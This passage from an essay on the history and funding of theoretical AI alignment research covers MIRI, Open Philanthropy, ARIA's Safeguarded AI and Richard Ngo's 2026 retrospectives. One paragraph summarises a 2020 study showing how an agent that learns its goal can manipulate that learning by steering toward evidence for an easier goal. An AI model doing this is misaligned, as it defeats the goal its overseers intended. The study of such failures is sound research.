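For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article on the fund's launch in July 2025, reports that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical projects on alignment and oversight the year before. It also reports that ARIA had committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to produce mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

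| Source of money | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's income, 2020 | About $6.4 million | All its work, including much private research |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | About $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight |
| ARIA, announced 2024 | £59 million | Safeguarded AI |
| The Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 projects, theoretical and experimental |
| Former MIRI theorists, from 2024 | Small grants and individual donations | Agent foundations |

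The British programmes count against a strict machine-learning version of the thesis, because large funders were now willing to pay for mathematics. They offer less help to research on MIRI's own problems. Safeguarded AI is closest to formal verification, which MIRI had left out of its agenda as too crowded. That field has an established community, which can respond quickly when a large programme opens. A handful of researchers without an institution, students or recent publications would find it harder to compete with 800 applications.

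### Theory about learning systems

Some of the mathematics that has attracted interest is about systems that learn. Singular learning theory relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of its loss, which measures its error. Computational mechanics describes what a predictor must remember about the past to forecast the future. Researchers can derive predictions from both and check them against trained networks.

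MIRI's associates also did some work of this kind. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong and three researchers at DeepMind, one of the largest AI companies, including Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, studied agents that learn their goal while they act. They showed how such an agent can manipulate what it learns, for instance by steering towards evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy, and found conditions under which it cannot. The paper contains theorems about ideal agents, but it is about a learning process, and it attracted co-authors from DeepMind.

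The boundary between the two kinds of theory is not sharp. Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a way to apply learning theory to problems that had seemed incompatible with it, including several from the agenda. In a 2026 discussion, one participant gave singular learning theory, computational mechanics, some game theory and a theory of agents based on causal diagrams as examples of promising work outside agent foundations. Richard Ngo, an agent foundations researcher, replied that at least the last two were part of agent foundations. Anyone counting theorists or their funding will therefore get very different totals depending on where they set the boundary.

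### Was the field right to follow machine learning?

That discussion was about the first of several retrospectives that Ngo published in 2026. He had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. He acknowledged that readers might now suspect him of promoting his own subject.

Ngo believes that science advances mainly through new concepts, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research where people consistently look for them. He blamed Open Philanthropy for judging MIRI largely by its standing among machine-learning researchers, many of whom did not yet take the danger seriously. He thought the foundation and the researchers it supported had redefined what counted as alignment research and left theory as a niche.

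This is a fair criticism of using popularity as evidence, but the foundation had also relied on its technical advisers, who did take the danger seriously.

In his second retrospective, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo conceded a point to Paul Christiano, who had argued that people might build very capable AI with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have vindicated that prediction, but he distinguishes it from the research strategy that came with it. Even if developers build an AI without understanding intelligence, such an understanding might still help somebody align it. Ngo therefore now pursues agent foundations to align neural networks rather than to design a replacement for them.

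This answers the objection that nobody is building the kind of AI that MIRI's theory describes. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because it now has to cover systems that nobody designed with it in mind. A convincing success would be a result from agent foundations that helped someone predict or fix a fault in a trained network. Daniel Dewey looked for something close to this in 2017 and could not find it.

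Ngo also complains that safety research done through machine learning helped companies build more powerful AI. OpenAI's safety researchers developed methods for training language models on human preferences, and the company used those methods to build ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Christiano has replied that ordinary training on good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that holding back would only have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. Ngo is unpersuaded because people used the same argument to defend speeding up almost every ingredient of AI progress, though he does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

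If Ngo is right about ChatGPT, companies had a commercial reason to fund this research that they did not have for logical induction. Problems posed in machine-learning terms may therefore have drawn company funding partly because the results improved products. That would not explain why academics also took up problems such as side effects, where the commercial benefit was less obvious.

One participant pointed out that theory carries a similar risk. If new concepts are as powerful as Ngo believes, they should help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. This concern was one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy. Ngo had some intuitions about why conceptual work would favour safety but agreed that he still had to fill this gap in his argument.

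Wei Dai objected to the flattering picture of early MIRI, recalling that it had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been paying for that attempt. When asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited MIRI's statement of it from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former MIRI researcher's report that the institute had been recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theoretical problems. MIRI never completed that step, so the dangerous part never began.

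Others doubted that the theory Ngo hopes for exists. One critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, though he granted that some fields remain messy. Another participant pointed out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. A third replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. Both were partly right, but Black could heat water and measure the result, while MIRI had no comparable way to test its ideas in 2014.

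The success of language models has also made some people more optimistic about doing without such a theory. The 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that researchers are about 10% to 20% of the way to a solution, and credits much of the improvement to the properties of language models and to progress in aligning them. Its author still expects the work to finish too late at the current pace, and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast.

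One of the earliest contributors to agent foundations, whom the FairBot paper cites for its main result, saw little connection between the field and the alignment of the AI systems that companies are now developing. This contributor called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. In 2013 Muehlhauser had expected precise problems to attract people who found them fun, whether or not they thought the work was important.
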